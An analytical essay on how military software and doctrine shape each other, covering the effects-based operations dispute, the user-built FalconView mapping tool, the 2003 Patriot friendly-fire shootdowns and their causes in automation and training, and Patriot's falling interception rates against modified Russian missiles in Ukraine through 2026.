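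Much of Mattis's evidence came from Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006. Studies after the war blamed Israel's poor performance partly on its faith in precision air attack and on a new doctrine that its officers found incomprehensible. But the Israeli army also had another new theory, a planning method called Systemic Operational Design, which included a step called "rival as rationale". Jackson quotes a critic's list of confusing terms, and one of them, "rival system rationale", sounds much more like this method than like effects-based operations. Davison (2006), in *Systemic Operational Design (SOD)*, recommended the method as more adaptive than effects-based operations, and according to Gregor, the US Army had at first championed it as an alternative. Some of the confusion that Mattis blamed on effects-based operations therefore probably came from Systemic Operational Design.

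The two sides also drew opposite lessons from the 1991 Gulf War. Mattis counted it among the wars in which precision strikes alone had proved ineffective. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits 38 days of air attack with weakening the Iraqi army so badly that the ground offensive took only four days. Since Iraq faced both an air attack and a ground offensive, the war can't show what either would have achieved alone.

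Deptula argued that Mattis had condemned a distorted version of the method. He said Joint Forces Command had gone against the spirit of the original idea by building a checklist of dozens of steps for achieving a "certified" effects-based operation. "Certified" seems to have meant that a staff had followed the checklist, not that anyone had tested its predictions. Even Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general and the method's most persistent critic, agreed that the command's version had done the most damage.

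Hukill made a similar case from the manuals. Air Force doctrine included the warning that predicting outcomes could "never be a perfect science", and joint doctrine contained similar cautions. These passages are good evidence of what the method's advocates officially believed, but weaker evidence of what staffs did, because by Hukill's account Air Force doctrine did not explain the method well until 2004, and joint doctrine not until 2006. Pacific Command's staff had its two weeks of training in 2003, before either explanation was available.

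Gregor, a social scientist at an Army college, thought that both sides had argued too much about philosophy. Social scientists can't be certain about cause and effect, but they can collect enough cases to show which actions tend to work. He conceded that early system-of-systems analyses were "merely collections of facts", because staffs hadn't defined the problem before studying it. But he doubted that the alternative, a commander's intuition, was any better, since it rests on the few cases one person has seen. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal asked for more troops in Afghanistan while reporting that his command still needed to develop ways of measuring progress. Gregor asked how McChrystal knew, without those measures, that the current strategy was failing.

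This is the best reply to Mattis, because an unpredictable enemy is a reason to measure results more carefully. But it doesn't justify the promise of prediction, which Mattis was right to criticize.

Both sides also had institutional interests. An Army colonel wrote that many senior Army leaders saw the method as a way to move money from land forces to the Air Force, while airmen suspected Mattis of trying to keep airpower in a supporting role.

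### FalconView

Pilots have changed military software by writing their own. Lindsay describes how Air Force pilots in the early 1980s wrote flight-planning programs on cheap home computers and shared them on floppy disks. The official system that arrived in 1986 was the size of a refrigerator and took four people to lift. Many pilots avoided it whenever they could, but they still needed it to load flight data into newer F-16s. That changed when two Air National Guard majors, who carved their first prototype out of wood, built a device that loaded the data from an ordinary PC.

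In 1993 Robert Sandford found money for the Georgia Tech Research Institute to write FalconView, a map program for PCs. The sponsors put the word "simulation" in the project's title so they could use an existing Army contract instead of negotiating a new one. FalconView reached F-16 crews in June 1994 and had about 13,000 users by 1997, when the Air Force officially adopted the planning package that contained it. The Navy followed in 1998 and the Army in 2002, according to *Department Of Defense Usage of FalconView*.

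Meanwhile, the services began work on an official replacement for FalconView. By early 2006, no certified version was in service, and Lindsay expected the replacement to cost more than $1 billion in its first decade, compared with about $20 million for all versions of FalconView. FalconView was still in wide use in 2014 (GTRI, *The Bird's Eye*, 2014).

Managers of the official planning system had demanded that the FalconView software not let crews draw enemy threats on the map, but the next version let them. Crews who learned that a missile battery had moved could then redraw its range themselves, which removes most of the delay in updating that kind of information.

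Certification limited what users could do, and some found ways around it. Paul Hastert, an Air Force Reserve officer, knew he was unlikely to get an unapproved program onto the network of an air operations centre, so he wrote his tool, Excel2FV, as a macro inside a Word document because Word was already approved. It converted lists of targets and other data into FalconView overlays. During the 2002 battle in Afghanistan's Shahikot valley, Hastert modified it almost daily as officers asked for changes. One of them told Lindsay that it had saved lives countless times. But such rapid changes left little time for independent testing, and an error in converting coordinates could have put a target in the wrong place.

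Lindsay had used FalconView as a naval officer and helped to improve another user-built program, so he writes as a sympathetic insider. His case is also of limited use for understanding weapons software, because FalconView displays maps and plans and doesn't recommend firing at anything. Even in mission planning, newer aircraft such as the F-35 needed the official replacement to fly. He gives strong evidence that users will rebuild the tools around a certified system, but he doesn't show that they can alter the certified rules inside one.

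### Posen, Rosen and March

Doctrinal changes that appear to come from software may have other causes. Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces left to themselves tend to keep their doctrine, and that it changes when an outside threat alarms political leaders enough to intervene. Hegseth's 2026 directives on shooting down drones fit this argument well. Mattis's order is a weaker fit because it came from a general, though he issued it after hard experience in Iraq and another army's failure in Lebanon.

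Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), put more weight on careers. He argued that peacetime innovation succeeds when senior officers create a path to promotion for younger officers with new skills. Lindsay found much evidence for this. Pilots earned promotion by flying, not programming, and one popular Navy program faded after the officers who supported it moved to other jobs. FalconView survived partly because Air National Guard rules let one of its supporters stay in the same headquarters for eight years.

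The organisation theorist James March argued in 1991 that organisations tend to refine what they already do well, because this brings quicker and more certain rewards than trying something new. The official planning systems followed this pattern. When managers designed a replacement for FalconView in 1998, they copied its use of PCs but kept their usual way of buying software, which involved hundreds of engineers and managers and little contact with pilots.

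Suppose an approved rule uses a threshold of 200 metres per second, and the enemy then acquires slower missiles. Each explanation implies something different about that rule.

| Explanation | What should happen to the threshold | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Posen: outside pressure | It stays until a defeat or an alarming threat brings in political leaders | Officers change it in quiet years without outside pressure |
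| Rosen: officers' careers | It changes once officers who understand the software reach senior posts | It changes while software work still harms careers |
| March: refinement | Engineers adjust the number but keep speed as the test | The force replaces the speed test before it has failed badly |
| Lindsay: users | Crews build their own workaround, and the official version follows | Crews know the rule is wrong and have the means to work around it, but don't |

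Several of these could be true of the same rule. Crews might find a workaround that managers ignore until a defeat forces them to adopt it.

### Telling which way the influence runs

Dates are the easiest evidence to check when asking whether doctrine shaped the software or the software shaped doctrine. Deptula was planning by effects in 1991, years before Joint Forces Command added its computer modelling, so the idea shaped the tools first. The command's procedure then shaped training. In collateral damage estimation, the services have replaced the software several times but kept the same five levels, which suggests that the written method shapes the software. FalconView is the clearest case of software shaping the written rules, since pilots were using it before the Air Force made it compulsory on any aircraft.

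Dates can be misleading, however, if new intelligence about the enemy changes both the manual and the software. A better test is to trace a software value chosen for a purely technical reason. Suppose a radar can't reliably measure speeds below 200 metres per second, so programmers set the threshold there. If courses then start teaching that attacking missiles fly faster than that, the software has shaped doctrine, because nothing known about the enemy supports the lesson. If the manual already contained the figure and the programmers copied it, doctrine has shaped the software. Researchers could also check whether training diverges between two units with the same manuals when only one receives a new program.

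A little over four years after Mattis's order, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force was preparing new doctrine that again favoured an effects-based approach, this time without the computer modelling. Airmen evidently still believed in the idea after the tools were withdrawn.

Armed forces can also keep an outdated picture of the enemy without software. In the 1980s, according to Davison, American intelligence analysts worked largely by rote, matching the positions of enemy units to Warsaw Pact doctrine to infer the enemy's intentions. The underlying method, predicting an enemy's actions from its past patterns, lost most of its value for planning campaigns when the Soviet Union collapsed, but it was still part of American planning doctrine in 2006.

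## When the rules did not fit the war: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In 2003 the US Army deployed Patriot air-defence batteries to Kuwait with software designed for a different kind of war. The batteries worked in a way that suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying. The batteries shot down two of those aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard.

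### An automatic mode from a nuclear defence system

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van with two or three operators. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software classifies tracks, sends the IFF query and recommends an action, and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the software also fires unless an operator stops it.

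In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, recalls one of the main contractor's engineers telling him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Near-complete automation made sense for Safeguard because the alternative was a nuclear explosion. Patriot works much lower, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army initially advised crews not to use it.

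In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched the Patriot to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to work through each step. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system, despite a deadly software failure at Dhahran. It first claimed 45 intercepts in 47 attempts, then cut the figure to 24 destroyed warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation, thought the best evidence supported no more than four.

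Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on the automatic mode, but persuaded nobody. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites a 1996 Pentagon report of "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests earlier that decade. The military confirmed similar problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a Patriot unit with simulated missiles would have shot down four F-16s flying together.

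### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry into the first shootdown. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Before the flight, ground crew had tested its encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, and found it working. On the way back, the aircrew checked that the switches were in the right positions. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any IFF interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit.

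At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the pilot had just begun to descend towards the base. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado's descent matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, so the crew's screen showed one heading straight for them. The system sent the IFF question and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

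Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The RAF board estimated one minute. Hawley gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), while The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the software's classification to the aircraft's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals, but the board's estimate is probably the most reliable because the board had witness statements from both countries.

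The board named eight contributory factors.

| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad |
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to stop a crew firing in self-defence at a mislabelled friendly aircraft |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and practised on generic threats more than on Iraqi ones or false alarms |
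| A battery working alone | Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| The battery's IFF procedures | It had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about |
| Routes and airspace control | The return procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were and where they could fire |
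| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

Of the causes of the Tornado shootdown, only the IFF fault was a component failure. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, uses the case to argue that accidents in complex systems often come from how the parts interact, and can happen even when every part works. The shootdown fits this argument fairly well. For example, there was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the aircrew could use it only if they knew that theirs had failed.

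The board thought the classification criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria might have missed a weapon that Iraq had acquired in secret, but the broad criteria endangered friendly pilots, who were doing nearly all the flying. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, although nobody could be sure of that on the third night.

The rules of engagement added little protection. They let a battery defend itself against an anti-radiation missile, but the crew relied on the software to identify such missiles. If the software mislabeled an aircraft as one, the rules allowed the crew to fire on it.

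If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have been fatal if the track had been a real missile. FlightGlobal reports that the newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found they had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence. That finding seems fair to the crew, but it also means another crew following the same rules could have done the same thing.

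### The F-16 that fired first

The next day, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, in Iraq. Fox News reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. The crew in Kuwait had wrongly thought it faced this same kind of weapon.

The pilot apparently mistook the battery for an Iraqi one. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of testing, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot "did the right thing". Coyle also asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the sky. But neither of the crews that shot down an aircraft believed it was shooting at one, so an order to leave aircraft alone would not have helped while the software was labelling them as missiles.

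### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, some commanders wanted a second check before their batteries fired. They kept the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone switched the launchers back to ready.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account of what followed. One Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for a missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the jet's pilot,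 Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley describes the order differently. The officer in charge at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Combined with the safeguard that commanders had added after the Tornado shootdown, this meant that the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either didn't know that this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

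Hawley also says that the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference between radars. In this account, the interceptor flew towards a ballistic missile that didn't exist, switched on its own seeker and locked onto White's jet, which happened to be nearby. According to Central Command's summary, the operators instead mistook the jet itself for a missile. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so it will be hard to settle which account is right.

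Either way, the three confirmations were weaker evidence than they appeared. Like the conditions in the invented four-condition rule, they were not independent, because the operators shared reports and the same interference may have affected similar radars.

Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been with the battalion during the invasion. He saw false missile tracks on its screens in the weeks before the war. Once, a contractor's employee burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down an F/A-18. An internal Army report said a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but nobody had passed this on to units in Kuwait.

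According to Riggs's unnamed sources, the operators could have pressed a key to see whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the launchers fired before anyone did. Another battery about 100 miles to the south had more time. Its screens showed the second F/A-18 as a missile, but its officers examined the flight data and held their fire despite orders to launch. If this is accurate, the system contained the information needed to correct the label, and whether a crew used it depended largely on how close the supposed missile was.

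The Army's board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer at the command centre. Hawley thought this unjust, since the crews had done what the Army taught them to do. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### The Defense Science Board's verdict

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified, but the public summary calls the missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The task force counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The batteries also held fire on six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control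 Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

Critics had reason to be wary after the exaggerated claims of 1991. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, said soon after the 2003 war that he would accept the new figures only if he saw the data, and that Iraq's short-range missiles were easier to hit than Scuds. The task force partly agreed, since these missiles were fairly slow and didn't break up in flight. But it thought they were somewhat demanding targets, because the batteries had to cover large areas and intercept the missiles at high altitude in case they contained chemical weapons. Its judgement relied partly on observations from other sensors, which makes it stronger evidence than the Army's first claims in 1991.

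The task force was much more critical of how friendly aircraft were protected. It found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. An Army briefing had already described electronic identification as having "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The task force also found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft were a long way from sharing one picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone".

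The remaining problem was how the Army had set Patriot up to operate. The "largely automatic" setup, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot had nine missiles to engage in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each missile. The task force recommended giving operators more control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training.

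### Two errors, eleven engagements and 41,000 flights

American batteries made eleven engagements in the war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. (CBS News made it three aircraft out of twelve by counting the F-16, though that battery did not fire.) The two errors look very different depending on what one divides them by:

2 ÷ 11 = 18 per cent of engagements

2 ÷ 41,000 = 1 in 20,500 flights

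The second figure is roughly the risk to a friendly aircraft on a single flight. The first is the chance that an engagement was a mistake, and it is so much higher because there were so few real missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two errors would have been only 0.2 per cent of engagements:

2 ÷ 902 = 0.2 per cent

A force expecting heavy attacks could accept an error rate that proved far too high in Iraq. With only nine missiles to engage, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights to keep mistakes to 1 per cent of engagements.

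Ordinary testing could hardly have established that. By the 3/n bound, 1,000 test encounters without a wrongful engagement show only that the rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. Over the whole war, that would still allow:

0.003 × 41,000 = 123 wrongful engagements

This is an upper limit rather than a forecast. But a system with the error rate seen in Iraq would complete 1,000 independent trials without a mistake about 95 per cent of the time. Showing that the rate was below one in 450,000 would take around 1.35 million error-free trials.

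These calculations treat flights as independent trials, which they weren't. Many aircraft used the same return routes past the same batteries, and one source of interference could produce many false tracks. Some flights probably never came within range of a Patriot, while several batteries may have detected the same flight. If each of about 60 batteries had detected every flight, there would have been 2.46 million encounters and one wrongful engagement in every 1.23 million. Two events are also too few to measure a rate precisely. The 18 per cent is a count of what happened, so these problems don't change it, but they make it a poor basis for predicting what would happen in another war.

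Tests and exercises had exposed the problem repeatedly before the war, even though careful tests could easily have missed an error this rare. More trials would have given a better estimate of the error rate, but the Army already had enough evidence to act.

### Hawley's account of the crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how the Army had got into this position. Vane described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the investigations, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

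The team traced the problem to design decisions made years earlier. The designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests showed that the software misclassified tracks. The developers assumed that operators would catch these mistakes, but according to Hawley, nobody tested that assumption. The test findings did not reach the training courses either.

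Instructors taught crews "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", a phrase Hawley quotes. Training consisted largely of drills, and crews qualified by performing them correctly. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training. After 1991, the Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if a person formally decides.

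Hawley had been warning about this since 1992, so he had a stake in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board and the Army's board of inquiry reached similar conclusions about trust and training. The RAF board, which had no stake in Army training, listed the same faults.

Crews taught to doubt the software could hesitate too long and let a missile through. One soldier Riggs interviewed had wondered whether the first real Iraqi missile was another false track. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who insist on checking every track. He wanted crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) quotes the Defense Science Board's recommendation that crews practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

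### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, made the fastest change. After White's death, it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved the shot. This protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The restriction was never tested in that war, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

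Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from firing at a track until an operator explicitly agrees (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It serves the purpose commanders had in putting launchers on standby, without the risk that readying them would trigger a launch.

A larger software update, PDB-6, was meant to fix many of the faults the war had exposed. For its test in 2006, the Army also added a coordination centre at battalion level, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis ship, so that the decision to fire would no longer rest with two people in a van. Hawley, who helped to evaluate the test, reports that simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that the update increased some operators' workload and demanded more expertise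 than Army training provided.

Hawley's team then worked with the Army's air-defence school on a different kind of training, in which experts coached crews through difficult cases. The trial went well, and units could later get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. It also kept moving people to new jobs before they became experts. By 2017 instructors were teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its labels, but courses were not much longer.

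The testing office, DOT&E, repeatedly found that training didn't prepare operators for complex engagements. It reported this after tests of three earlier software versions and again in its report for the 2017 financial year. At one point, it noted that there was no money to fix the training and that managers had decided to accept the risk to the coming operational test. The version under test in the 2017 financial year was supposed to reduce false tracks and improve IFF. Fourteen years after a crew mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, the Army had still not fired at a target representing one. DOT&E was still asking for this test to check whether the Army's simulations of such missiles were accurate.

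Patriot crews and other air defenders can still mistake friendly jets for missiles. On 22 December 2024, during a Houthi attack, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 after identifying it as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

The Congressional Research Service reported in August 2026 that Patriot still has an automatic mode, but that the Army no longer uses it because of the past fratricides. According to Hawley, that change would have prevented the unintended launch that killed White. It would not necessarily have saved the Tornado, because in the RAF board's account a crew decided to fire based on the software's label.

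## How adversaries exploit fixed rules and how fast the rules are revised

The rules behind the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 failed because the war differed from the one their writers had expected, not because of anything Iraq did. But an opponent who works out how a rule behaves can make it fail on purpose, and can keep doing so until somebody changes it.

### A game with two attack profiles

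A simple game with invented numbers shows how much a predictable rule can weaken a defense. An attacker's missiles can follow either of two flight profiles, A or B. The defender has two approved rule sets, one tuned to each profile. The table gives the share of missiles the defender intercepts.

| | Attacker uses A | Attacker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules tuned to A | 60% | 10% |
| Rules tuned to B | 10% | 60% |

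If the defender always uses the rules for A and the attacker knows it, the attacker uses B and the defender stops 10 per cent of attacks. Engineers could improve the rules for A to stop 90 per cent of A attacks instead of 60, but this wouldn't help because the attacker never uses A.

Now suppose the defender tosses a coin before each attack to decide which rules to load. Whichever profile the attacker uses, the expected result is the same:

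0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 per cent

An attacker who knows both rule sets in detail, and knows about the coin, still cannot push the figure below 35 per cent without finding out which set is loaded that night. Any other mix guarantees less. For example, a defender who used the rules for A 70 per cent of the time would face profile B and stop only 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 per cent.

Randomising has drawbacks that the game leaves out. Testers must approve two rule sets, crews must learn both, and neighbouring units lose some of the predictability that makes certified software useful to them. It also wastes good intelligence, since a defender who knows that the attacker can only use A should load the rules for A and stop 60 per cent. If engineers could write one rule set that stopped 45 per cent of either profile, it would do better than randomising. But broad rules can cause misidentification.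 In 2003, very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles contributed to a Patriot crew mistaking a Tornado for one.

### Adding revision lag

Most forces try to keep a single rule set up to date. Suppose the attacker changes profile every 90 days and the defender takes 60 days to field rules that fit. The rules are then out of date for two-thirds of the time, and average interception is:

(60 × 10 + 30 × 60) ÷ 90 ≈ 27 per cent

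This is worse than a coin toss, even though the defender ends every cycle with the right rules. Revising the rules works better than a coin toss only if the lag is shorter than 45 days, half the attacker's cycle. With a lag of 20 days, the defender would stop about 49 per cent.

How often the attacker changes tactics matters as much as how fast the defender revises its rules. If the attacker changed tactics every 60 days, each new rule set would be obsolete on the day it arrived. The defender's success rate would stay at 10 per cent indefinitely, even though it revised its rules as fast as before.

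The model overstates the defender's disadvantage when an attacker goes back to profile A. The defender already has approved rules for A, so the second revision should take only as long as installing them. Attackers also need time to notice that their missiles are failing, then to modify, test and build new ones. The model understates the defender's disadvantage by assuming that the defender always has an interceptor to fire, which has not been true in Ukraine.

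### Patriot against modified Russian missiles

To intercept a ballistic missile, a Patriot battery has to predict where the missile will be several seconds ahead. The prediction depends on assumptions about how such missiles fly. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, said in May 2025 that some Russian missiles were now manoeuvring on the way down, which made it harder for Patriot's software to calculate the interception point. TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* reports his remarks and a similar judgement that the US Defense Intelligence Agency gave to American inspectors general. The agency cited an attack on 28 June, when Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles, and one on 9 July, when it shot down or "suppressed" seven of 13.

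The best-known figures came that autumn from the Financial Times, which analysed Ukrainian Air Force data compiled by the Center for Information Resilience, a research group in London. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses*, the analysis found that Ukraine intercepted 37 per cent of Russian ballistic missiles in August 2025 and 6 per cent in September, although Russia fired fewer in September. The missiles, the ground-launched Iskander-M and the air-launched Kinzhal, dived steeply or swerved near their targets. A Western official told the newspaper that the falling interception rate was the first sign of the upgrade. If so, the defenders learned of the change only by failing to intercept missiles, and the delay in revising their rules began before they knew a revision was needed.

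The fall from 37 to 6 per cent looks much like the game, in which the attacker switches profile and the rules are suddenly wrong, but the dates don't fit as well. Ihnat described the manoeuvres in May, and the American examples are from June and July. If manoeuvring alone had defeated the software, the rate should have been low in August too. Russia may have improved the missiles again in September, or fitted the existing change to more of them, but that is a guess.

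The September figure also rests on few missiles. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol IX*, counted 188 cruise and ballistic missiles that month, of which about 20 per cent were ballistic:

0.2 × 188 ≈ 38 ballistic missiles

0.06 × 38 ≈ 2 interceptions

Two successes are a thin basis for a monthly rate, especially when the results come in clumps. RUSI's *Iskander*, a commentary from a British defence institute, found that Ukraine tends to stop either nearly all the ballistic missiles in an attack or none. From June to September 2025 it stopped none in 36 of 50 attacks, while six engagements produced 52 of its 67 interceptions. In one of them Ukraine shot down all eight missiles. One more night like that in September would have lifted the month's rate from 6 per cent to about 26:

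(2 + 8) ÷ 38 ≈ 26 per cent

The commentary still finds a downward trend since about 2024 in places known to have a Patriot launcher, such as Kyiv and Odesa. This trend is stronger evidence than a comparison of two months.

The Russians seem to have changed how they used the Iskander's ability to manoeuvre, which had been public for six years. RUSI quotes a 2019 article from a Russian engineering association that described the missile's path as controlled and constantly changing. Physical limits constrain a ballistic missile more than a truck, but the Iskander could manoeuvre more than its usual flight path suggested.

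### Explanations other than manoeuvring

Some of the competing explanations would also mean that Patriot's rules had become outdated. Others would mean that the rules hardly mattered.

A steeper flight path, which belongs to the first group, would give crews less time and let the missile turn more sharply, but it would shorten the missile's range. RUSI considers it plausible because many of the recent targets were fairly close to Russian-held territory. The main objection is that Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, has hit test targets that flew much faster than an Iskander, so sharp turns by a slower missile should not defeat it. Better decoys would fit reports of a Russian software upgrade, and Ihnat mentioned radar decoys in May, but the commentary found no concrete evidence of an improvement.

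Attack size is a weaker explanation for Ukraine's failures to intercept ballistic missiles in 2025. Russia had fired large mixed salvos since the start of the war, and ballistic missiles are easy to tell apart from slower drones. By some readings of the data, Ukraine did better when more Iskanders arrived together. On 29 October 2025 it stopped 592 drones and 21 of 43 cruise missiles but none of nine ballistic missiles, so its defences do not appear to have simply lost track of the incoming targets.

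National interception rates also include missiles that never came near a Patriot battery. Ukraine had only about six, and a missile aimed at a town without one doesn't test Patriot's rules. Ukraine intercepted 227 of the 939 Iskanders and Kinzhals fired between September 2022 and late October 2025, or 24 per cent. So the rate was low long before anyone reported a modified missile.

### Interception in 2026

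Manoeuvring looks less decisive in the figures for 2026. *Україна кардинально змінила тактику застосування Patriot через дефіцит ракет* (Texty.org.ua, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of New York Times reporting, gives Air Force totals of 521 ballistic missiles launched and 164 shot down from January to early July. The New Voice of Ukraine (2026), in *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*, reports that Ukraine stopped 26 of an estimated 331 from September to late November.

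| Period | Launched | Intercepted | Share | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to early summer 2025 | 128 | 20 | 16% | RUSI |
| June to September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% | RUSI |
| September 2025 alone | about 38 | about 2 | 6% | The Moscow Times, Welsch |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% | RUSI |
| January to early July 2026 | 521 | 164 | 31% | Texty.org.ua |
| September to late November 2026 | about 331 | 26 | 8% | The New Voice of Ukraine |

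The rows are not strictly comparable. The Air Force did not publish the number of launches for the last period, so that total is an estimate by OSINT Frontline Data Lab, and it includes 83 hypersonic missiles. Even so, a rate of 31 per cent in the first half of 2026 is evidence against the idea that the modified missiles had made Patriot useless. Updated software may have helped. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025) reports that Ukraine was passing data from its engagements to the Pentagon and American manufacturers, who used it to update the system. Officials said the updates often lagged behind Russia's changes but did not say by how many days, so outsiders cannot put Ukraine's real lag into the model.

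A simpler explanation for the collapse in the autumn of 2026 is that Ukraine was running out of interceptors. Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) estimates that the American stock of Patriot missiles had fallen by at least 65 per cent, largely because of the war with Iran, although the Pentagon said it still had a deep arsenal. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, Washington had not approved deliveries of eight interceptors due in September, ten in October and ten in November.

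Those 28 interceptors would not have been nearly enough. If every one had arrived and hit a different missile, the rate for the period would have been:

(26 + 28) ÷ 331 ≈ 16 per cent

Suppose batteries with perfect rules stop 60 per cent of the missiles they engage, but have interceptors for only one incoming missile in seven. They would stop about 9 per cent of all incoming missiles. With so few interceptors, better software could prevent some from being wasted but could not raise the national interception rate much.

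Axe (2026), in *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?*, puts the October rate at 7 per cent and takes Russia's capacity to be as many as 190 launches a month. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026), only 11 of those targets are Iskander-M or KN-23 ballistic missiles. (The KN-23 is a similar North Korean design.)

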